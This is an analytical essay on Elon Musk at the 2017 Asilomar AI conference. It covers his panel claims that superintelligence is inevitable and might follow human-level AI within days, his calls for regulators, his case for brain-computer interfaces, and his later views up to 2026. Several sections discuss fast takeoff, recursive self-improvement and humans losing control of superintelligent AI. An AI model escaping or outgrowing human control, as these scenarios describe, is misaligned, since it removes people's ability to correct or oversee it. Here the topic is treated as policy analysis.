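# Elon Musk at the 2017 Asilomar AI conference and his support for the Asilomar AI Principles

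## The January 2017 Asilomar conference and Musk's place in it

In January 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, joined about 150 researchers, executives and academics for a conference on artificial intelligence at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California. On the Saturday he sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence and said that the world was heading either for superintelligence or for the end of civilization. Later that month he publicly supported the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements on AI research, ethics and long-term risk that came out of the meeting. People remember the conference mainly for the Principles, but they return to Musk's part in it because he started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and they can judge it against his 2017 remarks.

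### The organisers and the site

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organised the conference. Its founders in 2014 were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. FLI's mission, according to its *About us* page, is to keep powerful technologies, including AI, from causing catastrophes on the largest scale and to turn them to good use. Volunteers ran the institute in its first years.

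The Asilomar conference followed one that FLI had held for a similar group in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015, with money from Tallinn. FLI kept journalists out and barred attendees from passing on a speaker's words without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" (An intelligence explosion is what would follow if AI became good enough at improving AI that each gain sped up the next.) The four speakers were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk. All four were on the Asilomar panel two years later, and at least three of the other five panelists had also been in Puerto Rico.

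The Puerto Rico meeting produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed the letter. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0* (quoted by SuperSummary) that the aim had been to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working".

FLI held its second meeting at Asilomar, a site scientists already knew for a February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Around 140 academic researchers attended that conference, along with journalists and company scientists. A few months earlier, the scientists doing these experiments had agreed to a voluntary pause, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. Lawyers at the conference warned them that less well-informed outsiders would take the lead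 on caution if they did not, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The participants then agreed on safety protocols for laboratory work. Some of FLI's invitees knew this history well. Katja Grace, for example, who attended both FLI meetings, wrote a case study of the 1975 conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

The parallel is limited. The biologists of 1975 had stopped particular experiments that they knew how to do, and they left with rules for doing them. Nobody at the 2017 meeting was building a superintelligence, and the participants instead agreed on general commitments about a technology whose eventual form they disagreed about.

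### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI about as capable as a person across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. An AI skilled at only one task is neither. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, but it could only play Go. OpenAI (2015) described the AI systems of the day as impressive but narrow when it announced its founding.

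Much of the argument at Asilomar was about the gap between two thresholds, human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and the organisers gave each its own session. People who expect human-level AI may still doubt that machines will go far beyond it, and those who expect both may disagree about whether the second step will take days or decades.

### The programme and the panel

The conference opened with a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January and closed at lunch on Sunday 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), published for FLI, lists five three-hour working sessions. Friday's sessions covered progress since the Puerto Rico conference and then economics, with a panel on how automation might leave people without income or purpose. Saturday morning's session on human-level AI covered whether and when it would arrive, and how to make systems robust against crashes and hacking. The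 superintelligence session ran from three to six that afternoon, and Sunday morning's session covered law, policy and ethics. A separate two-day workshop for FLI grant recipients preceded the conference.

The Saturday afternoon session started with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Musk's panel came next and discussed what was likely to happen if people succeeded in building human-level AI, and what the panellists would like to happen. A second panel, on technical research, followed. Musk gave no talk, and his name appears nowhere else on the programme. FLI billed him as the head of Tesla and SpaceX, although he was also co-chair of OpenAI at the time.

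Tegmark moderated, as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) records. The nine panelists had very different relations to the institute:

| Panelist | Position in January 2017 | Tie to FLI, its grants or its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman | Computer scientist at Cornell | On the organising committee; held an FLI grant |
| David Chalmers | Philosopher of mind at New York University | None on the conference page |
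| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Sponsor; gave the money that started the grants |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Co-founder of FLI; sponsor |
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford philosopher, author of *Superintelligence* (2014) | Held an FLI grant |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist at Google | None on the conference page |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook | On the organising committee; held an FLI grant |
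| Sam Harris | Neuroscientist, author and podcaster | None on the conference page |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | Helped organise the 2015 meeting |

### What Musk brought with him

By 2017 Musk had been warning about AI in public for two and a half years. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI to keep an eye on it, and he brought up the film *The Terminator*, as The Register (2014) reported. That August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His best-known warning came on 24 October 2014, in answer to an audience question at MIT. He guessed that AI was the biggest threat to humanity's survival, and compared developing it to summoning a demon that the summoner wrongly believes he can control.

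At MIT, he also called for regulatory oversight, but the transcripts differ on whether he was giving his own opinion or that of scientists. In The Register's version, he said scientists increasingly thought some oversight was needed. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) and CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* both quote him as saying that he was increasingly inclined to think this himself. Since two of the three transcripts agree, the call for regulation was very probably his own.

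Musk also held to these views in private. In November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to dinner with two of the company's AI researchers and two other executives, who tried to change his mind. They failed, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times article that relies here on Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun later spoke at Asilomar, on the morning of Musk's panel.

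On 15 January 2015, less than two weeks after he spoke in Puerto Rico, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) reproduced his reason, which was that leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered and he agreed with them. He meant the signatories of the open letter from FLI's own meeting.

Eleven months later he helped to found OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and became its co-chair alongside Sam Altman. Musk and the other backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The laboratory gave Musk a stake in the race he was warning about. In a February 2016 email he told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three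 years. He urged them to recruit the best people in the world with more urgency. Musk was suing OpenAI when it chose which emails to publish (OpenAI, 2024), but the wording is his own. (He had resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).) The email means that Musk shared the Asilomar stage with the head of the laboratory he most wanted OpenAI to catch.

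### How independent was he?

Conn names Musk as one of the conference's five sponsors, with Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project. Musk also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded and which had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. Three of the other eight panelists, Russell, Selman and Bostrom, held grants from the programme that Musk's gift had started. Given these ties, he was not a neutral outside expert, and neither his seat on the panel nor any politeness he met there is evidence that the field had examined his arguments and found them sound.

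Musk's donation to FLI is also not good evidence that he had bought the agreement he found. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before Musk gave FLI anything, and Musk recommended the book, so the influence ran at least partly from Bostrom to Musk. A review panel, not Musk, chose the grantees, selecting 37 projects from nearly 300 applications in a first round worth about $6 million, which his terms spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy staff attended the panel's final meeting and judged that it had decided on the quality of the proposals. They were not entirely disinterested, since Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the same round and FLI staff reviewed its write-up before publication. Still, Open Philanthropy used the write-up to criticize FLI for making the pool of very strong proposals sound larger than it was.

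FLI did not echo Musk's rhetoric either. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, when FLI announced the Musk-funded grants in July 2015, that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". FLI has since moved further from Musk. Its *Finances* page now names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor by far and rules out money from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. That is FLI's policy in 2026, though, and is poor evidence about FLI in 2017.

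### What the meeting was for

The Future of Life Institute wrote in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that it wanted to find out what vision of AI the research community shared, "should it exist". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who attended, called the event in part a "coming-out party for AI safety research" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. As he saw it, the organizers offered researchers free food and a few days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and slipped an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle. He thought this let anyone embarrassed by that afternoon say that they had come for the rest and had only listened to Musk because they happened to be nearby.

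Alexander illustrated the need for this with a story from one of the best-received talks. A postdoc had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else. A conference full of eminent people applauding the subject solves that problem, because everyone there sees that the others take it seriously. Alexander thought it had worked very well, and that it had also created an impression of consensus "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

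The timetable mostly supports his account. Superintelligence had one session in five, right after human-level AI, and the sessions before and after these two covered less contested subjects. The grant holders' workshop also included a panel on what could go wrong with AGI. His doubt about the consensus held up too. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke at Asilomar, and in March 2018 he told another conference that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, Metz reported. Yet the subject had become respectable. Allan Dafoe, an Oxford researcher on AI governance who had also been at Asilomar, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks of AI without seeming lost in science fiction. By then, both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety research groups.

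### The limits of the record

Much of what people said at Asilomar never became public. The participants met under what FLI called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and FLI posted talks and slides only with the speaker's approval. Alexander says conference policy discouraged attendees from describing who said what, so that people wouldn't worry about how others would report their remarks. His account therefore names almost no speakers and gives none of Musk's arguments.

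FLI expected to post nearly everything from the main sessions, and it came close to doing so. The gaps are in the breakout sessions, the meals and the Saturday banquet, where Musk could have talked with Hassabis, LeCun, Altman or Google co-founder Larry Page, who were all at the conference. No public account shows him qualifying his views or changing anyone's mind there. Metz described the panel in print seventeen months later, in a few paragraphs. The main evidence for what Musk argued is the video of the panel, which FLI had put on YouTube by 2 February 2017. In it, Musk speaks in short turns and shares a microphone with eight other people.

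## Musk's claim that superintelligence is coming and needs regulators

Tegmark opened the panel by asking everyone on stage whether superintelligence is possible, whether it will happen, and how long after human-level AI it would arrive.

All nine panelists thought superintelligence was possible. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* lists the assumptions behind that answer, including that intelligence is an engineering problem and that processing power can keep growing. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence is overblown, but even he grants part of the argument. His list of its premises in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* begins with the fact that thinking minds exist.

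The panelists could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated" when asked whether superintelligence will happen. Nearly all said yes, Bostrom said "probably", and Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it.

Musk jokingly answered "No", and the audience laughed because they knew his views. Accounts differ on the question he was answering. According to Metz, it was whether superintelligence is possible. According to Marketing AI Institute, it was whether superintelligence will happen, and The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) suggests the same, a little less clearly. The difference matters little, because Musk then said seriously that "we are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending".

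The panel disagreed about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Most said years, according to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017). Musk said it could be days. Nature World News (2017) reported that Hassabis said it would depend on which architecture reached human level first, and nobody put the gap above a hundred years. Tegmark said the timescale makes a huge difference. Governments and companies have time to notice and respond in a soft takeoff, which lasts years, but probably not in a hard takeoff, which lasts days or weeks.

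These answers were not predictions of when superintelligence would arrive, though they are easy to misread that way. Rufo Guerreschi, an advocate of global AI governance, took the whole panel to have agreed that it might be only years or a decade away, but Nature World News reported that Bostrom spoke of the next few decades.

### Superintelligence or the end of civilization

Musk's either/or came while he was trying to describe a good future. Having ruled out a future without superintelligence, he asked what sort of world people would want with it, and answered with brain-computer interfaces and widely shared AI. The two outcomes he named can also both happen, because superintelligence might be what ends civilization, as he had been warning since 2014. What he was really claiming is that nothing short of collapse will stop AI progress. That takes three premises:

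1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. People will go on improving AI for as long as they are able to.
3. No law, treaty, technical dead end or loss of interest will hold them back for as long as civilization lasts.

Given these, superintelligence will almost certainly arrive eventually. If the chance of it arriving in any one year is a steady 1%, the chance that it has still not arrived after 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. After 300 years it is about 5%. Almost any steady chance leads to the same result eventually, so the claim can be true whether superintelligence comes in 2030 or 2300.

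A long delay therefore doesn't contradict Musk, who gave no date, though it would matter a great deal to anyone using the extra decades for safety research. He would be wrong if a lasting ban pushed the yearly chance of superintelligence towards zero and kept it there. Tegmark later debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on whether to ban superintelligence, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Musk's either/or also leaves out the possibilities that progress reaches a technical plateau or that people decide capable but limited systems are enough.

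A permanent ban on superintelligence would be very hard to keep, because every country with enough chips would have to observe it even as the cost of building such a system fell. Countries that each want to set the global standard for AI will also struggle to agree on a ban. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Pekingnology reported. Musk was probably right that superintelligence is the likelier outcome if civilization lasts, but he presented a political judgment about what governments will do as if there were no choice to make.

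### "Only a matter of days"

Musk also made a much bolder claim about speed. If AI became as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", he said, it "could be only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity put together. Nature World News left out the "could" and reported this possibility as a prediction. Musk was also describing a different gap from the one Tegmark had asked about. Matching the best human is a higher bar than ordinary human-level AI, and surpassing all of humanity combined is a higher bar than superintelligence as most people define it.

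For this to happen, the AI has to be good at AI research in particular, and each improvement has to make the next one come faster (recursive self-improvement). The AI also has to get better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. And nothing slow, such as a long experiment or a shortage of chips, can hold up the work. If human researchers would need ten years to cross the gap, an AI that crossed it in ten days would have to work 365 times as fast, with no part of the job left at human pace.

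Bart Selman replied on the panel that AI would pass human ability in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time", and called this an uneven process. If he was right, there may be no single day on which AI becomes as smart as the most inventive human, and so no clear starting point for Musk's timeline.

Selman has turned out to be right about the unevenness. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports that Hassabis said at Davos in 2026 that AI was advancing fast in coding and mathematics, while the natural sciences were harder because results there are difficult to verify and need experiments. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same event that AI's growing ability to write code and do research was creating a self-improvement loop. AI is unusually good at the skills that AI research uses most, so one of Musk's premises looks much stronger than it did in 2017.

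AI's uneven abilities can also support Musk's claim. If AI reaches human level last in, say, laboratory science, it may by then be far better than people at nearly everything else. Superintelligence could then be close, because the years of progress towards it would have come before AI matched people in every area.

Even so, the two men at Davos were talking about years. Amodei expected AI at the level of Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and Hassabis gave even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Musk's own recent forecasts don't suggest days either. In September 2026 he told a G20 meeting that AI would probably reach "Stockfish level", a reference to a chess program that no human can beat, at digital and software tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to DRM News' *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (2026). Two months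 earlier he had said that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. These two milestones, which are close to those he named at Asilomar but not identical, would be more than three years apart.

At the G20 meeting, Musk also said he expected a 15-gigawatt power shortage at AI data centers by 2027, because chip production was growing by 40–50% a year and the electricity supply outside China was not keeping up. An AI can't build a power station in a few days, so nearly all the gains in a takeoff that fast would have to come from better software running on chips already installed. Nobody has ruled that out, but Musk gave no argument for it on the panel.

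### What the other panelists wanted to change

Bostrom thought the overall pace of progress toward superintelligence wasn't a good thing to try to influence, because such large forces were driving it. He preferred to make sure that whoever developed superintelligence first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition, according to Guerreschi's rough transcription in *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. He would have liked the whole process to go slowly, but could see that happening only if a single leader was able to stop and think.

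Relying on the leading AI project to slow down is in tension with Musk's wish for widely shared AI. A project can wait without being overtaken only if it has a comfortable lead, and no project would have one if a dozen were level. The plan also depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for caution and knowing when to do so.

Hassabis wanted the leading developers to agree on safety protocols, or at least to agree that their systems needed checking, even if that took three years. He worried that developers in a race would cut safety work because it adds nothing to capability, and he expected coordination to be hardest between governments. He also wanted more thought about how many of these systems there should be and who would set their goals. His plan, unlike Bostrom's, works without a clear leader, but it depends on rivals trusting each other. Musk, a rival, had told colleagues eleven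 months earlier to recruit more urgently because of DeepMind's progress.

Kurzweil doubted that engineers could solve the problem alone. He asked the audience to imagine a perfectly safe AI in a world whose politics had turned totalitarian. The engineers would have succeeded, but the outcome would still be terrible. Neither having a lead nor following a safety protocol would prevent that, so part of the work was political.

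According to Metz, Harris argued in a March 2018 debate in Palm Springs that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. On that view, even a distant arrival date is not reassuring, because the safety work might not be finished by then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up", and implied that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. Brooks had a point about the arms race, since there was limited evidence of one in early 2018, but that objection is much harder to make now.

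Guerreschi concluded that most of the panel had come to hope for international governance and regulation. Hassabis and Kurzweil come fairly close to that view, but Bostrom's main proposal, that the leading AI developer should have time to spare, does not.

### Why something inevitable needs regulators

Musk proposed a government agency to regulate AI. Guerreschi prints the remark without naming the speaker, but Big Think attributes its most memorable phrase to Musk, and the speaker mentions dealing with car regulators all the time. Musk said he was not the biggest fan of regulators, who were "a bit of a buzzkill", but that aircraft, cars, drugs and food all have them because they can endanger the public. He thought AI belonged in the same group and expected it to be regulated too.

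Calling a technology inevitable is consistent with asking for rules. Musk wanted regulators to make AI safer, as they had made aviation safer without trying to prevent flight. The comparison fails on timing, though, because regulators learned how to make aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes, which left the rest of the world intact to learn from them. If AI could outgrow humanity within days, as Musk had just said, people might have no chance to investigate what went wrong.

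Musk argued against waiting for harm before regulating AI when he spoke to US governors in Providence, Rhode Island, on 15 July 2017. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk first spoke about the danger to civilization, then said that robots would do everything better than people. *The Elon Interview That Everyone Should Read* (Frost, 2026) reproduces a longer text of his remarks, in which he said that regulation normally comes after many bad things have happened. The public protests, companies resist, and years later an agency appears. He thought that was tolerable for car accidents and faulty drugs, which harm some people but not society as a whole, but that with AI it would be too late. He added that few people would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a bad quarter.

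In the speech, Musk also made an argument he had not made at Asilomar. He said that if a company slows down on its own, its shareholders will point out that a competitor is going faster, so regulators must tell "all the teams in the game" to pause and make sure the technology is safe (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). This is Hassabis's coordination problem, with a government enforcing the solution. It is the best argument Musk made about AI in 2017, because it explains why well-meaning companies would still race. It also weakens his fatalism, because if a regulator can make every team pause, people can choose the pace of AI, at least within one country.

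Less than three weeks later, Musk softened his tone. Zuckerberg had called his views "pretty irresponsible", and Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. On a Tesla earnings call on 2 August, Musk said that government should at least have "insight", as distinct from oversight, so that officials could understand what was going on before deciding which rules public safety required. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and called reports to that effect a straw man, according to Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He had never asked for a permanent stop, but his new request was milder and less urgent than his earlier call for regulators to make everyone pause "pronto".

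### The inevitability claim after 2017

In July 2023 Musk said he was starting xAI because human-level AI was coming anyway and spectators don't get to decide the outcome. He also objected to a "unipolar" future in which one company had a monopoly. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported his theory that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI would be safe because it would find people more interesting than rocks and keep humanity around. Shin pointed out that an AI could find people interesting and still treat them horribly.

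By July 2025 Musk sounded more resigned. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

A year later he told The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to the summary in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported that in the same interview he said there was no point in trying to stop or slow superintelligence, because it couldn't be done. He chose to look on the bright side. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests", since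 his companies are building the AI systems and robots. Forecasts this specific deserve some doubt anyway. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, responding to his prediction in that interview that money won't matter by 2036, told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that nobody can really predict what the future will look like.

His view of regulators had changed more than his view of AI. According to Fortune (2026), he now wanted the leading companies to review each other's most advanced models before release and to hold a call about safety every few weeks, with government as a last resort. At the G20 meeting in September, he argued that new technologies should be "default legal". The best objection to this comes from his own 2017 speech, in which he said that companies under pressure from shareholders would not slow down unless a regulator made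 all of them do it. SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, has since gone public and gained many more shareholders.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Seven weeks earlier Musk had said that slowing down was impossible. The most charitable reading is that he thinks no company can slow down alone but would welcome all of them slowing down together, which is roughly what he told the governors, though a three-word post is little evidence for this. President Trump rejected the idea within two days and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

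### Does "it will come anyway" justify building it?

Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, mocked Musk's explanation of why his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Musk gave the writer Walter Isaacson a clearer reason that same month, in an interview broadcast in October. According to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said he could not stop the industry, so he would rather take part and try to influence its direction than stand and watch.

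This is a serious argument. If superintelligence will arrive whatever Musk does, his staying out only changes who builds it. A developer at the frontier can choose how to train its own models, hire people who care about safety, show rivals that a precaution is practical, and get a hearing from governments. A critic outside the industry can do less of this. The argument requires only that Musk be more careful than whoever would otherwise have taken his place, not that he be especially wise. One more competitor might also prevent the monopoly he fears.

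Even if superintelligence "will come anyway", a new company affects when it arrives and how carefully people build it. By Musk's own account of shareholders, each additional competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down. If every developer enters because the others will build it regardless, their combined decisions produce much of the inevitability that each of them cites. A few large companies and governments could agree to end this cycle, and Musk runs one of those companies.

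Musk's forecast that people will lose control of AI makes it even harder to argue for steering it. He told Isaacson that if digital intelligence reached a million times the biological total, it was hard to imagine people controlling it, any more than chimpanzees could give orders to humans. He hoped that such an AI would have little interest in ruling people, just as people mostly leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. But chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for other purposes. If Musk is right about control, a builder can influence such an AI only through the values it manages to instill beforehand, and the ones he plans to instill are still curiosity and truth-seeking.

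On balance, the argument that superintelligence is inevitable can excuse joining the race only if the developer is more careful than its rivals and pushes for a binding slowdown whenever one is achievable. Only the conduct of Musk's company can show whether it meets those conditions.

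## Musk's case for brain-computer interfaces and widely shared AI

Musk told the panel that two things would most likely make a future with superintelligence a good one: a fast, direct link between brains and computers, and AI that anyone can have. He covered this in about three minutes of the video. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People with phones and computers are already cyborgs. Anyone with an internet connection, he said, has more power than the President of the United States had 30 years earlier.
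2. These devices form a third layer of the mind, the digital tertiary layer, but the link to it is slow. In Guerreschi's rough transcription, Musk says the constraint is "particularly in the output".
3. A high-bandwidth interface to the cortex would fix this, and the digital layer would then work as part of the person.
4. AI would therefore be "tied to our will", and to the sum of what all individuals want.
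5. If everyone has it, nobody can use it to rule the rest. Musk thought the result would probably be "more egalitarian than today", as Big Think quotes him.

The two layers beneath the third are the limbic system, a loose name for structures deep in the brain that deal with emotion and basic drives, and the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles language and planning. Musk argued that these two exchange information so quickly that a person experiences them as one self. A phone might feel like part of that self too if its owner had a faster way to use it than typing with two thumbs.

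For the last step of his argument, Musk drew on Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt. Acton also held that liberty depends on dividing power and that concentrated power leads to despotism. Musk feared that a small group with AI-enhanced abilities would become "dictators" with "dominion over Earth".

The comparison with the president shows a weakness in Musk's case. Ronald Reagan couldn't search the web in January 1987, and phones have since given billions of people more information than he had. But almost none of them have his power over other people, such as the power to send an aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf.

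### How fast people already communicate

Engineers measure bandwidth in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To convert typing into bits, one needs to know how much information a character carries, and for English the answer is surprisingly little, because a reader can usually guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it at about one bit per character in 1951. By convention a word counts as five characters, so for someone typing 40 words a minute:

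40 words × 5 characters × 1 bit ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 3.3 bits per second

Shannon's estimate was really a range, from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which puts this typist somewhere between 2 and 4.3 bits per second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) made the same calculation for an advanced typist at 120 words a minute and got 10 bits per second. They then reviewed nearly a century of measurements, from reaction-time experiments to professional StarCraft, and concluded that human behaviour normally runs at about 10 bits per second. The table below compares their figures with three others. The pointing tests come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, announced the cursor score in May 2024.

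| Activity | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery | 0.3–0.5 | Hitting targets |
| Handwriting decoded from an implant, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | English text |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 3.3 | English text |
| Pointing with an ordinary mouse | 4.8–6.4 | Hitting targets |
| Speech decoded from an implant, 62 words a minute | 5.2 | English text |
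| Neuralink's first participant moving a cursor | 8.0 | Clicking squares in a grid |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 | English text |
| Following a talk at 160 words a minute | 13 | English text |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | Syllables |

These rows are only loosely comparable. Neuralink's test treats every square in the grid as equally likely, so each correct click earns full credit. If we scored the 40-word-per-minute typist that way, with 26 letters and a space all equally likely, the result would be about 16 bits per second instead of 3.3, though nobody types random letters that fast. The speech figure is also high because it makes less allowance for how much listeners can predict from context.

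Even so, the implants in the table are no faster than a healthy person's hands or voice. They greatly help people who can't move or speak, but Musk's argument at Asilomar was about everyone else, and a healthy person who finds typing slow can dictate.

### Is the bottleneck the channel or the brain?

Implants might still get much faster, but that would help only if the brain has more to send, and Zheng and Meister think it mostly doesn't. Their best evidence comes from tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he absorbed roughly 12 bits per second, close to the rate of a fast typist, with his hands barely involved. Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards at record speed comes to about 18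 bits per second.

People don't seem to take in information much faster than they can act on it, as they should if fingers were the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a rich inner life struggling to get out "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone.

Their main figure is rough, since their survey also includes reading at 28–45 bits per second and recognizing objects at 30–50. Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes a rival implant, has reason to want a higher limit, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he describes a similar one, with perception and behaviour staying below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. For the typist working at 40 words a minute, that would leave room for perhaps a fifteenfold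 gain, far less than Musk needs to bring people anywhere near a computer's speed.

However, Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that the estimates used against Musk all come from people doing ordinary tasks with ordinary bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist that no one has measured. Jiang doubts that it would be faster by orders of magnitude. An implant can pick up a word that someone is about to say, is reading silently or has decided not to say, but only the first is a message. The person still has to choose and confirm the message, and more electrodes don't obviously speed that up. Software can reduce some of the choosing by predicting what the person wants, as a phone does when it finishes a word, so early gains could be real.

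Musk would have good evidence for his claim if healthy people with implants could make deliberate, confirmed choices at several hundred bits per second, but nobody has shown anything close to that.

Bostrom had raised a related objection before the conference, in *Superintelligence*. A reader quotes the passage in the comments on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. Bostrom first notes that the surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency and memory. A severely disabled person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return, and could get most of the likely benefits from a screen and a keyboard.

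He also argues that sending the brain more data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the machinery that interprets the data improved as well. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is adapted to interpreting them. That machinery is almost the whole brain, so improving it would require a "whole brain prosthesis". Such a prosthesis would be human-level AI, which a computer can run without being implanted.

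This is a strong argument about input, but Musk was complaining mainly about output, where a person sends only a few bits per second. One commenter makes the same point. Another suggests a useful test, which is to ask whether a chess player working with a computer would do better with an implant. The implant would probably help a little in bullet chess, where each side has a minute or two for the whole game, and hardly at all at normal speed, because entering the moves takes so little of the player's time.

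### Would a faster link give a person control?

In September 2026 Musk said that people peak at about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). On his figures, a computer exchanging one trillion bits per second is ten billion times faster than a person today. Even if Zheng and Meister are wrong and an implant lets people send 1,000 bits per second, the computer would still be a billion times faster. Nobody could supervise such a system step by step, so people would need a way to control it without matching its speed.

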